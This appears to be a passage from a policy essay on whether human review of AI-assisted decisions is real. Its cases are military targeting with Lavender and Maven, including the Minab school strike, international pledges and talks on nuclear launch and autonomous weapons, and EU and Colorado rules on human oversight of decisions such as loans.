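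The reported check could have caught very few of these errors. It would have flagged a woman on the list, but not a male baker with the same name as a fighter.

The length of the list does not by itself explain the short reviews. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days for one officer. Reviews of 20 minutes each would have taken about 12,300 hours, or a month's work for 50 officers. That is a lot of staff in wartime, but an army able to bomb thousands of targets could probably have found them. The calculation assumes that the whole staff worked as this one officer did, and it includes every marked person, though the army did not necessarily try to strike them all.

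The Israeli military disputes much of this. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the military told the *Guardian* that Lavender is "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources on members of terrorist organisations. It denies using AI to identify terrorists and says it reviews targets carefully before striking them.

The army and the six officers disagree mainly about whether anyone checked each name on a list of likely militants against other evidence. The dispute over the word "database" matters less, because a database that combines phone records, photographs and informants' reports can produce such a list, and staff can treat it as a decision or as a starting point. The officers spoke anonymously and to one group of journalists, but they described their own work. The army could refute them with records showing how long analysts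 kept each file open and how many names they rejected.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, judges that the Israeli military used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but cautions that outsiders cannot settle the question without full access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. If so, reviewers would have gained little from studying the tools' output for longer and would have needed evidence from other sources.

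### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American staff planned much of the campaign with the Maven Smart System, software made by the data company Palantir. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. Google was the first contractor but left the project after more than 3,000 employees protested.

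Maven now combines more than 150 kinds of data on one map. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that it classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans. According to the same article, Trump ordered agencies the day before the war to stop using Anthropic's Claude, but Claude ranked targets inside Maven by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. If that is right, a language model was used at the step where lawyers are supposed to provide an independent check. A lawyer who starts from a fluent draft has to look for reasons against an attack that already has a written justification.

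Official statements are less specific. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (Centcom), which is running the war, said in March that "a variety of advanced AI tools" helped leaders decide faster than the enemy could react. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a total of 13,000 for the first month, or roughly 430 a day. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* cites the administration's figure of 11,000 at about the same point, or roughly 340 a day. Both rates fit a CSIS estimate, reported by Newsmax, that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

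A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that is not necessarily how long an officer had to judge each one, because staff had prepared the first day's targets beforehand and many people worked at once. Vision of Humanity, a website on peace research, describes a goal from the army's exercises with Maven of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. That figure also isn't necessarily the time a soldier would have for each decision. In those exercises, 20 soldiers handled a targeting workload that had needed 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 soldiers shared the thousand decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, which is hardly long enough to open a second source.

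The best evidence about review in the real war comes from officials involved in a Pentagon investigation, who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. They said that in earlier conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and assess how each would serve the operation. Before the attack on Iran, staff did much of this work in several minutes with Maven. The officials' account covers how staff built the lists, but how long lawyers and commanders then spent on each target is still secret.

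### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the *Los Angeles Times*, though other counts differ somewhat.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military in 2026.

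The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* adds, citing earlier *New York Times* reporting, that targeting staff used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. This seems to conflict with the 2018 commercial image. Either the military's images were older than reported, or nobody recognised what was in them.

Staff entered the site into Maven along with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. The officials said some people at Centcom expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information, and the investigators found that they had relied too much on its AI. Palantir said that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

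In March, former military officials had told the news site Semafor that "humans — not AI" were to blame, Military Times reports. That is compatible with the later account. People had mislabeled the school years before, and the software passed the label on. No public evidence shows that an algorithm mistook the school for a base, or that Claude ranked it or justified attacking it. The officials claim only that trust in the software was one of several reasons nobody caught the mistake, along with old intelligence, a hurried schedule and the loss of staff who protect civilians.

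Staff thought Maven verified its data, while its maker thought the staff did. This misunderstanding closely resembles Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of a weapon whose makers and users each leave part of the responsibility to the other. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that users often come to expect more from such tools than the contracts promise. Even if a contract assigns the duty to verify, an officer using the tool may never have read it.

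Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team had gone from ten members to one. These specialists map the schools, homes and clinics around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. The team did not review the Minab site. Such reviews had been routine in recent years but never mandatory, and commanders had chosen not to involve the team in planning. The officials did not know whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. But someone mapping the site's civilian surroundings would have had a reason to look for a school, and the school had a website they could have found.

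United Nations investigators reported in September that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another that day were indiscriminate attacks, which are a war crime. The investigators' report is not binding. The legal duty they describe is the same whether the unverified target came from a clerk or a program.

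### Answering for the strike

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that an American missile had hit the school. On 5 March Reuters reported that a first internal investigation had found US forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Four months later Trump told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

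According to the officials, the full Pentagon investigation had been nearly complete for several months by September. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. If they withheld it because of the elections, voters lost the information when it was most useful. O'Connor writes that the Pentagon had still not released the report on 26 November.

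The House committee's version of the 2027 defence act would require the Pentagon to send the committee the final report within 30 days of completion. Pentagon officials say the investigation is still under way, and the 30 days will not start as long as they keep saying so. A fixed deadline would be harder to avoid.

Congress can also use impeachment, a less precise tool. In November Thomas Massie, a departing Republican, joined 203 Democrats in trying to force a vote on impeaching Hegseth, but they fell eight votes short, according to Mother Jones' *Hegseth will probably be impeached next year* (2026). Massie's resolution cites Minab and the cuts to civilian-harm staff. In January Democrats will have enough House seats to impeach Hegseth, but probably not enough Senate seats to convict him. Impeachment would hold him accountable for the cuts and the rush, which were decisions made at his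 level, but it is poorly suited to finding out why Centcom staff thought Maven checked its own data.

### What the reviewers had

The known facts count against both armies under the five conditions for real authority, but outsiders cannot apply large parts of this test.

| Condition | Lavender in Gaza | Maven in Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Missing by the officers' account, since they did not have to see the raw intelligence | Missing for Minab; unknown for other targets |
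| Time | Missing if 20 seconds was typical | Short before the first day; time for final review is secret |
| Competence | Unknown | Doubtful, as some staff misunderstood what Maven checked |
| Power to stop | Officers could reject a name; how often they did is unknown | Commanders could refuse a target; how often they did is unknown |
| Freedom to refuse | Unknown | Unknown |

Information may be the most important condition at Minab. A reviewer who spent an hour on the site but consulted only the main database and the old images would have seen the same military label as one who spent a minute. She needed the 2019 note or a recent photograph, so more time would have helped only if she had used it to look outside Maven.

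Competence includes knowing how often the tool is wrong. Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, according to Defense Department data cited by Military Times. Staff who knew that figure had good reason to check a vehicle or launcher the software had picked out. But the figure does not cover the accuracy of labels that people typed into a database years earlier, and the error at Minab came from such a label.

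Freedom to refuse is the hardest condition to judge. Massie's resolution says Hegseth fired some of the most senior lawyers in the army, navy and air force, who advise commanders on the rules for using force. Junior lawyers could reasonably conclude that objecting would hurt their careers. This is an inference, and no public evidence shows that a lawyer kept quiet about an Iranian target.

An auditor with clearance could answer most of these questions from existing records. A rejection rate near zero would be alarming even if the software was good, because the army would have no evidence that its reviewers could stop anything.

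### Where the saved time went

Military defenders of these systems say that people still make the judgments after software has done the searching. Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led Centcom, told Task & Purpose that he favours AI in target selection because it can search huge amounts of data much faster than people. David Deptula, a retired air force general, distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. By his standard, both Lavender and Maven count as support as long as officers decide.

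The defence is plausible but incomplete. Suppose 20 staff have eight hours to prepare 40 targets, which allows four staff-hours per target. They spend three assembling the file and one checking it. If software assembles the files almost instantly, they can spend all four hours checking each target. They could instead check 160 targets for an hour each, as carefully as before, but they would make four times as many mistakes because there are four times as many targets. With 640 targets, they would have 15 minutes for each. The software is the same in all three cases, so the outcome depends on how many targets the commander demands.

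Critics think commanders put the number of targets ahead of reviewing them. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that armies use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that the time to review them is "exceedingly small". Abraham quotes a 2021 book, written before the war, by the man who later commanded Israel's intelligence unit 8200. It describes people as a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, a view that encourages using software to speed up approval.

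Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, also measures the gain by the number of targets. In March he said that 50 to 100 people had spent six months planning strikes on about a thousand targets in the 2003 war, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Even at 12 hours a day, that leaves five minutes per target. He was selling the product, and he claimed a fiftyfold gain when his figures imply more than a thousandfold. But he did not mention more careful checking as a benefit.

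The evidence from the first day in Iran supports the critics. The administration's demand for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets. The Pentagon had also cut back its checks for civilians just as its capacity to produce targets grew, and most of the people who did those checks had gone. At an hour per target, the one remaining specialist at Centcom would have needed 125 working days to check the thousand targets, and the old team of ten would have needed about two and a half weeks.

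The software may not have caused the hurry. A president who wanted a thousand strikes in a day might have demanded them without Maven, and staff working by hand might have checked even less. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, with no AI aboard, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed sailors. But Maven made the demand achievable with the available staff, which removed a practical reason for officers to ask for more time.

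Little evidence exists about whether AI has made strikes safer or more dangerous across many attacks. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines the American campaign in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's algorithms in December 2017. Civilian harm rose afterwards, and Shabibi found no evidence that the software had reduced it. The rise does not prove that Maven was responsible, because the campaign's pace and rules also affect civilian harm. The military began using Maven in Iraq and Syria also in December 2017, but the number of strikes it assisted there is still classified, so outsiders cannot compare them with other strikes.

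One development since Minab supports the defenders. Palantir has built a function into Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies and facts that would rule the target out. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. Before the war, Centcom staff had assumed that Maven did this. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. The new check still needs independent evidence to compare with the label, and it could make overreliance worse if staff take the absence of a flag as proof that a target is military.

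Lewis thinks the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results of an attack, because an army that doesn't assess its strikes cannot learn whether its tools help. The American record on this is poor. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to Shabibi, the vehicle held three farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, a father of five named Barakat, lost an arm. The military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

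## Agreements between states on nuclear launch and autonomous weapons

Armies shorten human review partly because they fear a faster enemy. The American commander in the Iran war praised his AI tools for helping leaders decide before the enemy could react. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says China's army wants the same advantage. A government that requires human approval may therefore fear losing to one that doesn't. If that fear is justified, no country can safely keep people in charge on its own, and rivals would have to agree to do it together.

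### The competitive argument as a game

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each choose whether their weapons must wait for an officer's approval or can attack without it. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number means a better result for the state that receives it.

| | B keeps approval | B removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A removes approval | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

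If two states both require officers to approve their weapons' decisions, neither has an advantage and the officers catch some of the machines' mistakes. If only one state removes this approval, its faster weapons give it an advantage over the other. If both remove it, their gains in speed cancel out and they make more mistakes.

A does better by removing approval whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps approval, and 1 instead of 0 if B removes it. B can reason the same way, so both end up with 1, although both would have preferred 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

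A promise to keep human approval changes nothing if neither side can check it. Suppose each state has a chance *p* of discovering a breach early enough to remove its own approval before a war. A state that cheats gets 4 if the other side doesn't notice and 1 if it does. Its average is 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*. Honesty is worth 3, so it is the better choice only if *p* is more than one third. When *p* is zero, cheating is always the better choice, and an honest state cannot prove that it is honest. Inspection must be better if cheating brings a bigger military advantage. If successful cheating were worth 9 instead of 4, *p* would have to be more than three quarters.

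The game treats the two states as equals, which real rivals may not be. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump said in September that America would not be "putting on brakes" on AI because it was "leading China by a lot". A state that expects to win an unrestricted contest might value it at 3.5, and would then reject even a treaty with perfect inspection. The game also assumes that a state gains more from speed than it loses from the mistakes speed causes, which is very doubtful for nuclear weapons.

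### Pledges on nuclear launch

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before. China's official summary included the same point, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024).

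The pledge is a political statement, not a treaty. It does not define human control or provide for inspections or penalties. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that little further cooperation on AI followed until the two countries agreed in May 2026 to start a dialogue.

Congress adopted a similar principle a month after the Lima meeting, in section 1638 of the 2025 defence authorisation act. The section states as American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A new president could drop a summit pledge alone but would need Congress to repeal this section. However, the section is a statement of policy with no penalty for violating it, and it concerns how the military carries out the president's decision more than how he reaches it.

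Britain, France and the United States made an earlier commitment in 2022, in a paper they submitted to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. This promise is broader than the one Biden and Xi made because "informing" also covers the warnings and assessments a leader receives.

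No comparable Russian pledge on AI is publicly known. In January 2022, Russia joined the other four nuclear-weapon states in the UK government's *Joint Statement Of the Leaders of the Five Nuclear-Weapon States*, which affirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" but doesn't cover who or what may launch the missiles. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, to pass on a launch order if an attack killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to take the last step.

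### What the pledges leave out

A leader can keep the decision to launch and still depend on a machine for everything she knows about the attack. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. The promise by Biden and Xi would allow an AI system to raise such an alarm, estimate how likely it was to be real and recommend a response. A president with a few minutes to decide could refuse the recommendation, but she might not have the time or the independent information to know that she should.

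The United States and China both show signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. The article also describes proposals by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in the US and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Sisson wants both countries to let only people start AI-enabled cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems. Otherwise, an automated program might attack by accident, and the country attacked would have minutes to work out whether anyone had ordered it. Jiang wants both countries to define "meaningful human control" in the same way, so that they can't use the term for different amounts of machine autonomy.

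The talks between the two governments in the autumn of 2026 have not closed these gaps. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. China's account of the summit also affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes these steps as confidence-building measures, voluntary ways for rivals to reduce misunderstandings, and notes that they have no enforcement or verification.

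The channel could still help with errors. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Sisson told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Paul Triolo, an adviser on Chinese technology policy, pointed out that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's state news agency gave a vaguer account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to ensure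 that AI "remains under human control". VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Taken literally, Bessent's version forbids almost nothing. If a president orders an invasion and machines choose every target afterwards, a human has still been involved in a major military operation. The 200 drones over a foreign town would also comply, because senior officials approved the operation and an officer is watching the map.

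Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in a declaration that repeated that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. HotNews.ro's *Ce prevede „declarația de pace” în patru puncte difuzată de China* lists its four points, none of which concerns AI or control over launches. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the dialogue has no timetable and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

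### Ten years of talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This treaty, adopted in 1980, has separate protocols, including ones on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The convention's 128 member states make decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

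The 2021 review conference ended without treaty talks because Russia, the United States and others opposed them. According to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, members merely acknowledged principles from 2019, under which people remain responsible for the use of autonomous weapons at all times, and sent the subject back to a group of experts. In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a binding treaty by 2026.

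The expert group's report, finished in September 2026, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and includes restrictions on systems that can't comply. But Russia and the United States had insisted on weakening the text, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version omits ethics, weapon design and development, and whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. By then, 70 of the 128 members supported negotiations on binding rules.

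On 29 October the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to five to call for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. China was among nine states that abstained, and it says it will support a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", as Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports. Such resolutions are not binding. In 2023 the same committee voted 164 to five for a milder resolution that asked the secretary-general to collect states' views, according to Computer Weekly's *UN disarmament body calls for global action on autonomous weapons* (2023). Governments had become willing to ask for more, but the number of opponents had not fallen.

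### The review conference of November 2026

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument before the conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Khaama Press reports that about 100 countries favoured binding rules. The conference's Swiss president proposed a two-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. A campaigner told Reuters that Britain, Germany and France suggested negotiations that left open whether the result would be binding (Cyprus Mail, *US and Russia resist binding rules on AI weapons*, 2026). The United States wanted five years of talks on a non-binding document.

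Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers, including the European Union, speak only at the end of each session. No other state supported the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published by an advocacy group that wants a treaty, gives the most detailed account of the last night. Supporters of a treaty gave up one phrase after another to win over Russia and the United States. A "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft asked members to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and its chief delegate was said to have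 no instructions to accept any negotiations. By half past three, the text asked members only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The removal of "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate may matter more than the removal of "negotiate", because diplomats can draft a text without being told to "negotiate" it, but they can now fulfil their mandate with a document that forbids nothing. A group of experts has two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reports. The conference went further than the one in 2021, which gave the experts no such task. But the consensus rule still applies, so Russia or the United States can block a binding text in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

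### Does existing law already cover these weapons?

The United States, Russia and Israel argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. That law already requires armies to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. In 2021 the American delegation argued that a non-binding text would help clarify what the law requires and promote responsible conduct. India and Turkey also support the American preference for guidelines, according to Military Times' *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026). Opponents of a treaty could add that a weapon which spares civilians better than soldiers do should not be unlawful just because no human approved its attack.

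The Red Cross replies that the law does not sufficiently address the specific risks of autonomous weapons. Someone who activates one may not know what it will hit, or when and where, and so may be unable to judge beforehand how many civilians the attack will endanger. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects users cannot adequately predict or control, and to restrict the rest.

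Both sides agree that the law applies, but they disagree about whether it is specific enough. It clearly forbids the drones from attacking a crowded market to kill one fighter. It gives much less guidance on how long they may search without an officer approving each target, or how large an area they may cover. Guidelines could set those limits too, and states might agree on them sooner. But a commander who ignored them would not break any new binding rule, so other governments could use only the arguments they already have against him.

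Critics also say that delay favours the states already developing the weapons. Brazil's ambassador, Federico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Some campaigners now want willing states to negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines. Such a treaty could be adopted without Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country. It could still make the weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use.

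### Checking that a person approved

Satellites can count missile silos but can't show whether an officer approved an attack. A drone that waits for approval may differ from one that doesn't only in a software setting. An army could show inspectors drones that wait for approval in peacetime, then change the setting when a war began.

Observers disagree on whether fully autonomous weapons have already been used. The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*, an AFP report, says that Russia has reportedly used fully autonomous drones in Ukraine. IBTimes UK cites a German news agency as saying that experts see no evidence that anyone has yet used fully autonomous lethal weapons. A treaty that required human approval would need a way to settle such disputes.

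States could make their weapons record every approval in a log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, and let inspectors examine a sample after an attack. These logs would probably be the most useful evidence available, but armies would resist sharing them because they could reveal methods and sources. Inspectors would also need to know that they had seen all the weapons. Even a complete log would not show whether an officer had judged the target before approving it, so an officer who spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender would still have left a perfect record of human approval.

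When the expert group removed traceability from its report, it weakened the prospects for inspection as well as the text. If a system's decisions leave no usable record, its own army can't establish afterwards whether a person made them, let alone a rival. The Red Cross's proposed ban on weapons designed to target people might be a little easier to check, because inspectors could look at what a weapon's sensors and software are built to recognise. But a hidden software update could defeat that check too.

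### Why the nuclear commitment is firmer

| | Nuclear launch | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Nine nuclear-armed states | The convention's 128 members, other states and possibly armed groups |
| Gain from removing the person | Small, unless leaders expect to die before they can respond | Potentially large, because one person can't approve hundreds of attacks in time |
| Fear of error | Shared, since one mistake could destroy both sides | Weaker, since most victims may be foreign civilians or soldiers |
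| Verification | None | None |

Verification cannot explain the difference by itself, because neither commitment includes any. The number of actors explains part of it, since two presidents could agree on a sentence in one afternoon, whereas 128 governments each had a veto in Geneva. But when Trump and Xi discussed military AI in general, also as a pair, they reached an unwritten understanding limited to "major" operations. The comparison is imperfect because the American president had changed. Governments do not find nuclear agreements easy in general, either. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

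The small military gain and the shared fear of error explain more. In the game, removing human approval earns a state one extra point, whatever its rival does. Suppose each automated launch system also adds a risk of accidental nuclear war that takes 2 points from both states. If B keeps approval, A gets 3 points by keeping it too and 2 by removing it. If B removes approval, A gets −2 by keeping its own and −3 by removing it. A should therefore keep approval in either case, and can decide this without inspecting B's command centre.

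Any expected cost above one point has the same effect, but only if it falls on the state that removes approval. When an autonomous drone kills a farmer in another country, he and his family suffer most of the harm, and the government that sent the drone may lose very little. Its calculation then stays much as it was in the first table, so it will keep a promise only if it expects a rival to catch it cheating. A lack of verification therefore does more damage to an agreement on autonomous weapons than to one on nuclear launch.

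The same reasoning suggests that the nuclear pledge is firm largely because it required so little of either side. Biden and Xi promised not to do something neither had much reason to do, and their pledge left out warning and advice, where faster software is more tempting. A state that came to fear a sudden strike on its leaders might see more value in an automatic response, as the builders of Perimeter did, and the Lima pledge would not restrain it for long.

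## Human review of decisions about individuals in Europe and Colorado

Rules on human review should be easier to enforce at home than between states, because a court can order a bank to hand over its records, while governments find it hard to check whether a rival's officers approved an attack. In 2024 the European Union and Colorado each passed a law requiring human review of decisions such as those on jobs and loans. Neither law's review duties had taken effect by early December 2026. The EU has postponed its duties until December 2027 at the earliest, and Colorado has replaced its law with a narrower one due to start on 1 January 2027. Meanwhile, people in Europe can rely on an older data protection law.

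### What Europe's AI Act requires

The AI Act sets heavy duties for "high-risk" systems, which include programs that assess whether someone should get a job, a public benefit or a loan, according to the European Commission. It divides these duties between the provider that develops a system, such as a software company that builds a loan-scoring program, and the deployer that uses it, such as a bank.

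The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current text of the rule on human oversight, lists five things the provider must enable the system's overseer to do. The overseer might be, for example, a bank clerk using a program that scores loan applicants from 0 to 100.

The clerk must be able to understand what the program can and can't do, and to monitor it well enough to notice when something goes wrong. She needs to know, for example, if it works badly for people who recently moved to the country. She must also be able to interpret its output. A score of 62 could mean a 62% chance of repaying the loan or a better record than 62% of borrowers, and a clerk who confuses the two may refuse the wrong people.

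Article 14 of the EU AI Act also requires that the human reviewer be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is the weakest of the five requirements, because awareness of the bias often isn't enough to prevent it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals followed a discriminatory model as often as a fair one, even after a warning.

The other two abilities give the clerk power over the decision. In any particular case, she must be able to choose not to use the program, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. She must also be able to halt it safely, with a stop button or something similar. Halting a loan program is technically easy, but applications will pile up unless the bank still has staff who can decide them by hand. If it has dismissed those staff, she will be under great pressure not to press the button.

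The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the bank's own duties. The bank must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often assume an organisation chart is enough to show that they have assigned oversight. A chart can show that oversight is part of the clerk's job, but not that she has the training or authority to do it.

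| Condition for real authority | What Articles 14 and 26 require | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Information | She can understand the system and interpret its output | Independent evidence about the applicant |
| Time | Nothing specific | Any minimum time per case |
| Competence | She has the necessary competence and training | A test of how many errors she catches |
| Power to stop | She can override the output and halt the system, and has the authority to do so | Staff to take over when the system stops |
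| Freedom to refuse | She has the "necessary support" | Explicit protection from punishment |

The most serious omission is a minimum review time, particularly because Article 26 leaves the bank free to organise its own resources. A regulator could argue that a clerk with two minutes per file cannot oversee the system "effectively", as Article 14 requires. It might use the logs to prove how long she had. The bank could reply that neither article sets a minimum.

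### Face recognition and the military exclusion

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a railway station with a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

The Commission warns that even a 0.1% error rate matters when a system scans large crowds. Among 100,000 passengers, that rate would produce 100 false matches. If one checker wrongly confirmed 40% of them, 40 innocent people would be at risk. A second, equally skilled checker would reduce this to 16, but only if the two made their mistakes independently. Two checkers looking at the same blurred photograph would probably make many of the same mistakes.

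Police, migration, border and asylum authorities, which can detain people, are exempt from the two-person rule where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Article 26 provides some protection when police use such a system to search recorded footage for a suspect. They normally have to request authorisation within 48 hours from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and can be reviewed in court. They may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the match.

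The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a European army used Lavender or Maven only for those purposes, Article 14 would not require anyone to be able to override the system. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that the line between national security and ordinary public security is hard to draw. If police used the same program to look for both spies and burglars, the act should still cover it, because the program would not be used exclusively for national security.

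### When a score is a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to give their view, contest the result and have a human intervene.

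The word "solely" seems to let companies avoid the rule easily, either by paying a clerk to sign every refusal or by having one company calculate a score and another act on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, used the second arrangement as a defence in a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but said that the details were a trade secret and that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

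In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse applicants with an insufficient score. It also reasoned that a narrower reading would leave people without protection. The credit agency could withhold an explanation because it would not have made a decision, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

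The judgment makes such scoring unlawful unless one of Article 22's exceptions applies. The German court had serious doubts about whether German law provided one, because that law regulated the use of scores but not their creation. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains.

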